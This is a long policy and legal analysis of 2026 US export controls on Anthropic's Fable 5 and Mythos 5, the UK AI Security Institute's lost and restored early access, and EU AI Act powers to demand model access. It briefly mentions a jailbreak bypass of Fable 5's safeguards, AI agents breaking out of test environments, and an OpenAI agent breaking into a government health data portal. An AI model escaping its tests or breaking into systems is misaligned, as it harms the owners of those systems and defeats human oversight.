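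At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. This one required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model, according to News Times (2026), a Nigerian site that carried Bloomberg's report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that these included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

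According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, while the company described the order as taking effect immediately. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers the same day but kept its older models online.

### Why Anthropic cut off Americans too

The company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An AI developer may know a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, but none of these establishes citizenship. The ban also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, except permanent residents, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. A British engineer in California with a green card could use the models, but a British colleague on a work visa could not, even if they shared a company account.

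If Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans, it would have risked a penalty for every foreign user it missed. A total shutdown removed that risk, but it meant that a measure aimed at foreigners also took Mythos 5 away from US organisations that were using it to defend their networks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the administration that Sunday asking it to lift the restrictions. Reddie notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

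Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the same Mondaq article. With that data, it might be able to spare Americans if it has to block access again. American customers would welcome this, but allied testers could be worse off, because Washington would face much less pressure to end a ban that didn't affect Americans.

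### How access came back

Access returned in two steps, and the two models followed different paths.

| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick sent the first letter | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempted listed organisations | No customers | Listed organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
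| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models | The public, from 1 July | A set of US organisations; other partners still waiting |

In the second letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's talks with the government had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, which first reported the letter. An article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq says the second letter came one week after the first, but it dates them 12 and 26 June, two weeks apart.

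Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because it had a short list of known users whom officials could approve by name. Amazon's bypass concerned Fable 5. Anyone might use that model, so officials had to be satisfied with its safeguards before it could return.

The exemption also meant that Anthropic did not have to check users' nationalities, because a foreign engineer could use Mythos 5 if her employer was on the list. Lutnick could have given an allied institute access in the same way, by adding it to the annex.

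Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, researchers from the US center tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If the center thought the old safeguards were that strong, it's hard to see why the flaw justified a worldwide ban, but the public knows the center's opinion only from Anthropic.

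Fortune (2026) reported Lutnick's public explanation that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. He did not say what a developer would have to do to avoid the same treatment. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it was undermining global safety and governance.

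### What Anthropic gave in return

The exemption of 26 June was revocable. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of organisations "at any time". He also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, but gave no details.

Anthropic published fuller commitments on 30 June. It will give designated US government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also assign staff to work alongside government testers, provide computing power, notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

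It isn't clear whether Commerce made any of this a formal condition. Anthropic presented the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Either way, the dispute ended with Anthropic promising the US government more pre-release access than before. It made no such promise to allied governments, though it hoped the arrangement might be the start of a template for global coordination.

Not everyone regained access to Mythos 5 when the export controls ended. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more US and foreign partners. Two days later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models.

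Officials sometimes restricted access without a letter. DW reported that they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and that the company agreed and told the government who the partners were. Such a request can exclude an allied institute as effectively as a licence requirement, and it leaves the institute with no decision to appeal.

### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. A branch of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes and administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq identifies the two provisions that Lutnick relied on:

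- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act** allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the regulations** allows BIS to send an is-informed letter if there is an unacceptable risk that the exports will go to military intelligence in a country of concern, such as China or Russia.

Commerce has often used is-informed letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This one was new because it covered a model that people use over the internet and applied to every foreigner in the world.

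A frontier model normally stays on its developer's servers while customers send it prompts, so nothing obviously leaves the country. But export law also covers some transfers within the United States. If a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer who works there, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt probably isn't one, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release.

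If this argument is right, how far export law applies to a safety institute depends on how much access the institute has to the model. The Harvard essay accepts that giving someone the weights would probably be a release. An institute that only sends queries, even to a version with its safeguards off, would be in a much stronger legal position than one that receives the weights.

It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology". The term covers information necessary to develop, produce or use another product, and Lutnick did not identify one. Mayer Brown's lawyers also point to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules if no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when the firm wrote.

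The worldwide scope is also hard to defend under section 744.22, which concerns particular countries. To apply it to British testers, Commerce would have to argue that a model supplied to them might end up with Russian or Chinese military intelligence. That could happen if someone stole a log-in, but the risk is surely lower at a government institute than at most commercial customers.

Four House members from both parties also raised a procedural objection. In a letter of 18 June, they asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before it controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what the criteria for restoring access were and who would decide.

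### The government's case

No court heard the government's defence, but its main points are fairly easy to reconstruct. Lutnick had warned that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. Anthropic's own claims partly support this warning, since the company describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted much of the legal theory but accepted that the reported abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

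A foreign intelligence service that used such a model through a front company would get most of its benefit without having the weights. On this view, the distinction between using software and owning it matters less for AI than it did for ordinary cloud programs. According to the Harvard essay, Commerce is likely to add that a foreign laboratory could copy a model through distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing.

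The essay replies that the rules already deal with a similar case. Releasing the ready-to-run version of a program does not count as a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is good but perhaps not decisive, because a court might think that training a copy of a frontier model is easier and more harmful than reconstructing a program.

The government could also argue that each dangerous answer is controlled technology, an idea the Harvard essay credits to law professor Alan Rozenshtein. This argument avoids the difficulty over "release", because an answer does reach the user. However, Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not specify which answers were the problem.

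The export-control theory also fits the supposed danger poorly. A jailbreak works for an American criminal as well as for a Russian officer, so a flaw in the safeguards is a reason to restrict everyone or fix the flaw, but export law only let Lutnick restrict foreigners. He may have used it for lack of an alternative. *Just Security* suggests that without broader safety rules, one-off private directives may be Commerce's only option.

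Anthropic also disputed the danger. It reported that every other model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep that ability from anyone. Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted access to Fable 5 restored, so the claim needs independent confirmation. But Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence against it.

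The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about more than one developer, though some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that dispute is a possible motive.

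### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, a legal software company in San Jose, California, sued the government on 23 June after its development team in Canada lost access to Fable 5. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside and planned to ask for a preliminary order against enforcement, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported Legion's argument that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. Legion also invoked a legal protection for "informational materials" that limits the president's sanctions powers.

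Anthropic was not a party to Legion's suit and never challenged the controls in court. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the directive. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether remote use of a model is an export.

Congress might settle the question instead. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access, including a foreign person's use of a controlled item over the internet (Congress Docket, *Remote Access Security Act*). The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby News, *Remote Access Security Act*). In August, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it with the Senate's banking committee.

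Opponents of the June directive cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it used, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power that already existed. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that is in doubt. The bill would leave allied institutes in a worse position. A developer that wanted to keep supplying an institute can now at least argue in court that queries are not exports, but the bill would mostly remove that argument if it passed.

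### What happened to allied institutes?

There is no public evidence that Lutnick exempted allied safety institutes or mentioned them. The quoted terms of his first letter contain no exception for friendly governments, and the regulations treat an institute in London or Tokyo as foreign whatever its purpose. Under those terms, Anthropic needed a licence before it could let such an institute use either model.

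It is less certain whether any institute lost a working log-in on 12 June. Anthropic announced that it was removing access for "all users", which presumably included testers abroad, but it did not say whether it had separate arrangements with them. There is also no report that Anthropic applied for a licence on an institute's behalf. An individual licence could have worked for a single government laboratory, although it was impractical for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

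The British government tried to get an exemption for the whole country. Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, had officials lobby the White House over the first weekend, but a source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An unnamed US official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", in a story reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had indicated any relaxation was more likely to apply globally, as it eventually did for Fable 5. These reports concern British access in general and do not show whether ministers made a separate, narrower request for the institute.

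The 26 June exemption probably did not help allied institutes either. The full annex is not public, but Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations.

The UK institute had done its pre-launch work on Fable's safeguards before the ban, but it may not have tested the classifier that Anthropic rewrote during those two weeks. Anthropic credited the US center with testing the new version and did not mention the UK institute, which had done this kind of work on Anthropic's earlier models.

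By 25 July the UK institute was testing Mythos 5 with the cyber filters off. If the institute had lost access to that model, it regained it within 25 days of the US restoring foreign access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

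## How did the UK institute lose and regain early access in autumn 2026?

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which the UK AI Security Institute had not been able to test. Three weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. Neither government is known to have published the request or its withdrawal, so much of this account relies on reporters' unnamed sources.

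| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who the account comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only | Anthropic | On the record |
| September | The institute told a Commons committee that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1 | Its director, Henry de Zoete | On the record |
| Reported 24 September | The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | Two unnamed people who spoke to Politico, and a British official who spoke to Bloomberg | Never confirmed by ministers |
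| Reported 11 October | The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph | No public US confirmation |
| 12 October | The institute was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan | On the record |

### The exclusion from Mythos 5.1

Before September the institute had very good access to Anthropic's strongest models. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Parallel Parliament.

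Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners in Project Glasswing. According to ITPro, the Financial Times reported that the institute was not among them, and that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" by US technology companies. Anthropic did not explain the decision. According to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the Greek news site enikos.gr's account of Politico's report, Anthropic's launch announcement said it was working with the US government to extend access to more American and international partners as soon as possible. Anthropic was therefore probably not choosing its partners alone.

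Earlier signs of this came in August, when two people told CNBC that the US government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. The White House called participation "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

De Zoete acknowledged the exclusion in a letter to the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reported. He added that the institute still received some of the world's most capable models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

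This defence is reasonable if the aim is to learn how capable the best models have become, because a test of Astra gives a fair idea of what its rivals may soon be able to do. It is weaker for safeguards, because each company builds its own, and a test of OpenAI's classifiers will not reveal a flaw in Anthropic's.

The committee was already having trouble getting information from the institute. In a letter of 7 September, its chair, Liam Byrne, complained that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and had waited almost two months for a response (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He wanted a reply by 15 September. He did not mention Mythos 5.1, and it isn't clear whether de Zoete's letter was the reply. But a letter to this committee is the only known document in which the institute admitted losing access to a particular model. Ministers had a policy of not commenting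 on which models the institute received.

### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was due to meet President Trump in New York the same day. He was using his trip to the United Nations to argue that the UK institute should have a leading role in AI safety.

Politico published its story two days later, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official. The official said the White House wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before American partners received them. According to Mint, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, who had helped to halt the US center's public reports in June.

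The following day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The British government's public statement neither confirmed nor denied that the institute had lost early access, and said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic.

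The official's reason makes some sense for an unreleased model that is good at hacking. If the US government tests it first, agencies can use it to find and fix weaknesses before anyone abroad has it. Concern about such models was high that week. The day before Politico's story, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June, as CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* noted. But the argument is much weaker once a model is on general sale, because a foreign government can then use it like any other customer. Withholding access from the institute then only stops it from testing versions that customers don't get, such as one with its safeguards off.

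Some journalists have described the request in stronger terms than the evidence supports. Politico and Reuters wrote that the White House had "asked" the companies to stop sharing. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that it had "ordered" them to stop, while LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* used both "ban" and "asked". Bloomberg used "tells" in its headline and "requested" in its text. No one has produced an order, and a company that declined would not have broken any known rule.

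It is also uncertain whether the request caused the exclusion from Mythos 5.1. Butcher and LBC both say that it did. Politico wrote only that Anthropic "appears" to have followed the request, citing its decision on Mythos 5.1 as evidence. But Anthropic made that decision by 1 September, and none of these accounts gives a date for the request. The White House may have asked in August, or Anthropic may have kept to the approved list of partners it had been using since the summer and received the request later. The US government probably influenced the decision in either case, but this particular request would have caused the exclusion only in the first.

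### Was this already US policy?

The senior official defended the request by telling Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, only three weeks before the official spoke. The Cabinet Office publicised the test at the time as proof that the institute still had access.

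Both accounts could be true if the policy was for the US to test each model first. US officials may have finished with Astra early enough for the British to test it before launch. The same could apply to Fable 5, which both governments helped to test in June. The institute's early access would then depend on how quickly US testers worked. If they finished on the day of the launch, the institute would get no pre-release access, even though nobody had refused it.

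The official may also have been presenting a new restriction as an old one. Bloomberg called the request a "change of US policy", and the White House would have had less need to ask the companies in September if they were already following the rule. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that officials had preferred to go first for some time but began to insist on it only in late summer. The dates on which each government received Astra would settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the two governments seem to have published them.

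### How an informal request can stop access

Such a request works because the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary. The companies also had good reason to comply with the White House, because June's export controls had shown how quickly the US government could take a model off the market. Politico described the companies as having to choose between withholding models from the institute and risking the White House's displeasure.

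OpenAI had already accepted a similar request in June, for GPT-5.6. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the limited release was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been working with the administration on that release since before the export controls on Anthropic, so those controls did not prompt it to start cooperating.

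The White House published no order, no criteria for passing the US review and no deadline for finishing it. No procedure required anyone to notify the institute, and it had nobody to appeal to. By contrast, a licence requirement like the one in June comes with a signed letter, which a company can challenge in court and officials can amend with exemptions. One such exemption let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor.

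Outsiders also cannot easily tell when a company is acting on an informal government request. If Anthropic leaves the institute off a list of partners, it might be following the government's wishes, protecting a commercial secret or saving its staff work. The institute would need to know the reason, because it could try to persuade Anthropic itself if the concern were secrecy or workload, but would have to ask British ministers to deal with a government request.

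The request was in principle a suspension, since access was supposed to return once US testing was complete. But a team waiting for Opus 5.5 could not know whether it would get the model in a week or in three months.

### The reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The newspaper credited lobbying by Narayan. Reuters summarised the story the next day in a report carried by The Straits Times, writing that American developers could now give the institute early access without "running afoul" of the administration. Trump's representatives and both companies named in the original request did not immediately respond to Reuters.

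The Telegraph's mention of Google DeepMind is odd, because Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Perhaps the White House had also approached Google, or The Telegraph may have listed the companies whose models the institute usually tests. If Google DeepMind did hold models back, it did so less than a year after promising the institute "priority technical access".

Narayan's lobbying may well have worked, but the British government had an obvious interest in that explanation. The US testers may also have finished with the models, in which case the request would have lapsed anyway. Reuters saw the change as part of a softer line from Washington on international safety work, and noted that Trump's new AI task force had announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The White House has not given its reasons.

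On 12 October Narayan became the first minister since the reversal to speak publicly about the institute's access. He confirmed that its scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express noted that he did not name all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

His one example was Gemini, which Google makes, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies in Politico's report. He was confident about access more generally, but he spoke about the future, saying that as a result of the government's conversations "we will be able to test the latest generation of models". He did not say that Anthropic and OpenAI had already resumed supplying them.

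The minister credited with restoring access suggested that it might not last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology," he said, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." LBC reported that he planned to argue the same day that Britain should develop more of its own technology, so that it has more say over how AI shapes the future. In June the government had told the Lords that it was investing £1.6 billion in British AI, with £1.1 billion for hardware and £500 million for companies. Even if that money eventually helps to produce a British frontier developer, the institute will need American models in the meantime.

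### Which tests did the institute miss?

The institute certainly missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. This was probably the most serious loss, because the model had relaxed safeguards and was not on general sale, so the British testers could not open an account on launch day and test it from outside.

It is less clear whether the institute got early access to the models launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit, but it relies on Politico's report, and neither company had answered Kelly's questions. Nobody has reported whether OpenAI held back GPT-6 Sol. If the institute did not get early access to either model, it lost the chance to report flaws before launch, but it could probably still have tested the released versions as a customer,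 with their safeguards on.

There is no clear public evidence that the institute later tested Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol. Narayan did not name any of them in October, and the results the institute published on 1 December covered two other models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before release and with the model's safeguards off, so those results are the best evidence that it had regained deep early access to OpenAI's models.

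There is no equivalent evidence for Anthropic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the institute planned to run other companies' models on Zero Energy, the simulated network it used for those tests. So the institute had apparently not yet tried Anthropic's latest models there, though it may have tested them in other ways without publishing the results.

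The terms of the restored access are not public either. As Reuters summarised it, the Telegraph's report described what developers may do and mentioned no requirement to share anything. The US government might still insist on testing each model first, or might have agreed to a time limit for its review. It might also give the institute a model with its safeguards on but not one with them off. Each of these arrangements would be consistent with what Narayan said in October.

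At the end of November Burnham was still relying on persuasion. He spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, on 28 November. The Prime Minister's Office said he pressed them on their research, the pace of progress and what governments should do. His office did not mention Mythos 5.1 or the terms of the institute's access in its account of the calls.

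## What footing do the EU and other allies have?

The UK institute can test American models only while the developers and the White House allow it. The European Union has a law that lets its officials demand access to some AI models and fine a developer that refuses. Even so, in 2026 the British tested Anthropic's Mythos models months before the EU did.

Voluntary access can be early and deep, but the developer can end it at will. When the law requires access, the developer can't simply stop providing it, but officials must follow a procedure and can demand only what the law covers.

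### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models and adds duties for the most capable ones, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises the developers. It has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Three articles matter most here:

- **Article 91 (information):** The Commission may ask a developer for the documents the Act makes it keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) reproduces the text.
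- **Article 92 (access):** The AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
- **Article 101 (fines):** Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For OpenAI, 3% would come to just under €400 million on 2025 figures, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*.

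Article 92 is vague about the depth of access, so the European Commission specified it in July. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and may extend to everything the developer's own employees have. The developer must also remove constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, which presumably include refusals and filters. The Commission can set a minimum speed and volume for this access, and can make the developer switch off logging that would show what the testers did.

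On paper, this is deeper access than the UK institute is known to have had. Its testers have used helpful-only models and seen details of safeguards, but no developer is known to have given them the weights of a closed model.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with that developer or another over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts count against an expert but do not automatically rule one out. This could complicate appointments, because the most experienced private evaluators usually work with developers. METR, for example, agreed in November to assess OpenAI's training.

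### From a request to a fine

A dispute could go through six steps, although the Commission may skip some of them:

1. **Dialogue.** The AI Office may first discuss the developer's internal testing and safeguards with it.
2. **Request for information.** The Commission asks for documents or answers and sets a deadline.
3. **Access.** After the AI Office has consulted the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission issues a decision stating what access it wants, by when and why. It must also mention the possible fines.
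4. **Proceedings.** The Commission opens a formal case that could end in a fine.
5. **Preliminary findings.** The developer receives the findings, can see the documents behind them, and has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages.
6. **Decision.** The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each new investigative step restarts the clock, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

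The Commission can act faster if a developer appears to have breached the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health. It may then order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Otherwise, the whole process usually takes months or years, according to ZDFheute. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 12 weeks after Mythos 5, so a fine for withholding a model might come several versions too late to help a tester.

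### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the office and 29 August was a Saturday.

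One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the first use of the powers but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

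It is unclear whether these requests were binding. Mondaq calls requests under the Act legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, as opposed to general-purpose models, a company does not have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers of general-purpose models can be fined for not responding. Virkkunen later said that all the companies had answered, so the uncertainty made no practical difference in August.

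On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had broken out of test environments. It asked how many incidents there were, which happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall view. She admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

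She also said that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, a request for documents would not reveal everything, because a developer cannot hand over a record of behaviour it never noticed. The Commission would have to test the model to find out more, which is the purpose of Article 92.

By late November, there was no public sign that it had done so. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called the questions an investigation, but Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that requests for information come first and that investigations were also possible. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, likewise described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

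Limited staff may be one reason the EU is going slowly. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and no law to enforce. Politics may be another reason. An EU official told the news agency AFP that the EU's dependence on the United States affects how it enforces the Act, ZDFheute reports.

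### Can the Commission reach a model that isn't sold in Europe?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". It defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* shows both definitions beside the Commission's power of access. On a literal reading, the Commission has no right to test a model that is unreleased or that the developer supplies only to organisations in the United States.

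The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) notes that the rules on systemic risk apply to foreign developers when they place a model on the European market. Stan goes further, writing that the Commission can evaluate models before release. A developer might agree to that, but Article 92 does not mention unreleased models, and the definitions suggest that it does not cover them.

There are at least three arguments for a wider reach:

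The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* notes that the EU AI Act also applies where people in the EU use an AI system's output. The firm thinks it is unclear whether this would cover a model that is blocked in Europe but used to hack European systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports a Commission official's argument that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Other experts quoted there think it does not apply to such incidents.

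Even if the official is right, the argument does little to help a tester who wants early access. The Commission would gain its power only after the model had done something in Europe, so it would have no power over a dangerous model that stayed inside its test environment.

The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. CMS thinks Anthropic could probably still rely on it for Project Glasswing, but that is debatable, since the partners use Mythos to find flaws in real software. Even if the Commission showed that the exemption does not apply, that would not be enough, because a model can be in commercial use in America without being on the European market.

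The Commission could argue that a model is on the European market if another version of it is. This argument looks strongest for Mythos 5, which shares an underlying model with the public Fable 5. If Fable 5 is on the European market, the Commission could demand access to the underlying model without the safeguards. It does not seem to have made this argument in public. For Mythos 5.1, the argument would depend on whether Anthropic sells another version of the same model in Europe.

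No court has ruled on any of this. Punto Informatico expects the official's broad reading to lead to legal disputes. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are questioning how far the powers extend.

A clear victory in court would still leave a conflict with American law. Suppose the Commission ordered Anthropic to provide a model's weights while the US government forbade the export. Anthropic would face a fine in Europe if it refused and possible criminal penalties in the US if it complied, so it would probably refuse. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in extreme cases. That power would give the Commission no leverage over a model that the US government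 had already kept out of Europe.

### What the EU got by negotiating

Anthropic gave the first version of its Mythos model to about 40 organisations in April 2026, none of them in the EU, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*. The EU still had no access in mid-May, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI was quicker, giving the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber that month.

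In late May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then spent months arguing about the type and scope of access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Info.sk reports that they still had to settle what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. If that is accurate, the condition was unusual and risky for a cybersecurity agency to accept.

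Anthropic had also told Brussels that it needed Washington's permission, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*, which cites CNBC. CNBC's unnamed sources said the administration generally opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments because it wanted to stay ahead in AI. These reports date from around the start of June, before the export controls, so Washington seems to have had an informal say over foreign access to Mythos months before its September request about the UK institute.

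The controls of 12 June then cut off Europeans along with everyone else. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's technology spokesman, told Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (*US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). He called the risks a shared challenge and the shutdown a further reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

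Regnier neither claimed that the US had broken a treaty nor threatened a response. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reported that the Commission was examining the practical consequences for European users. Regnier objected to discrimination, so his objection would not apply to a measure that treated American and European organisations alike.

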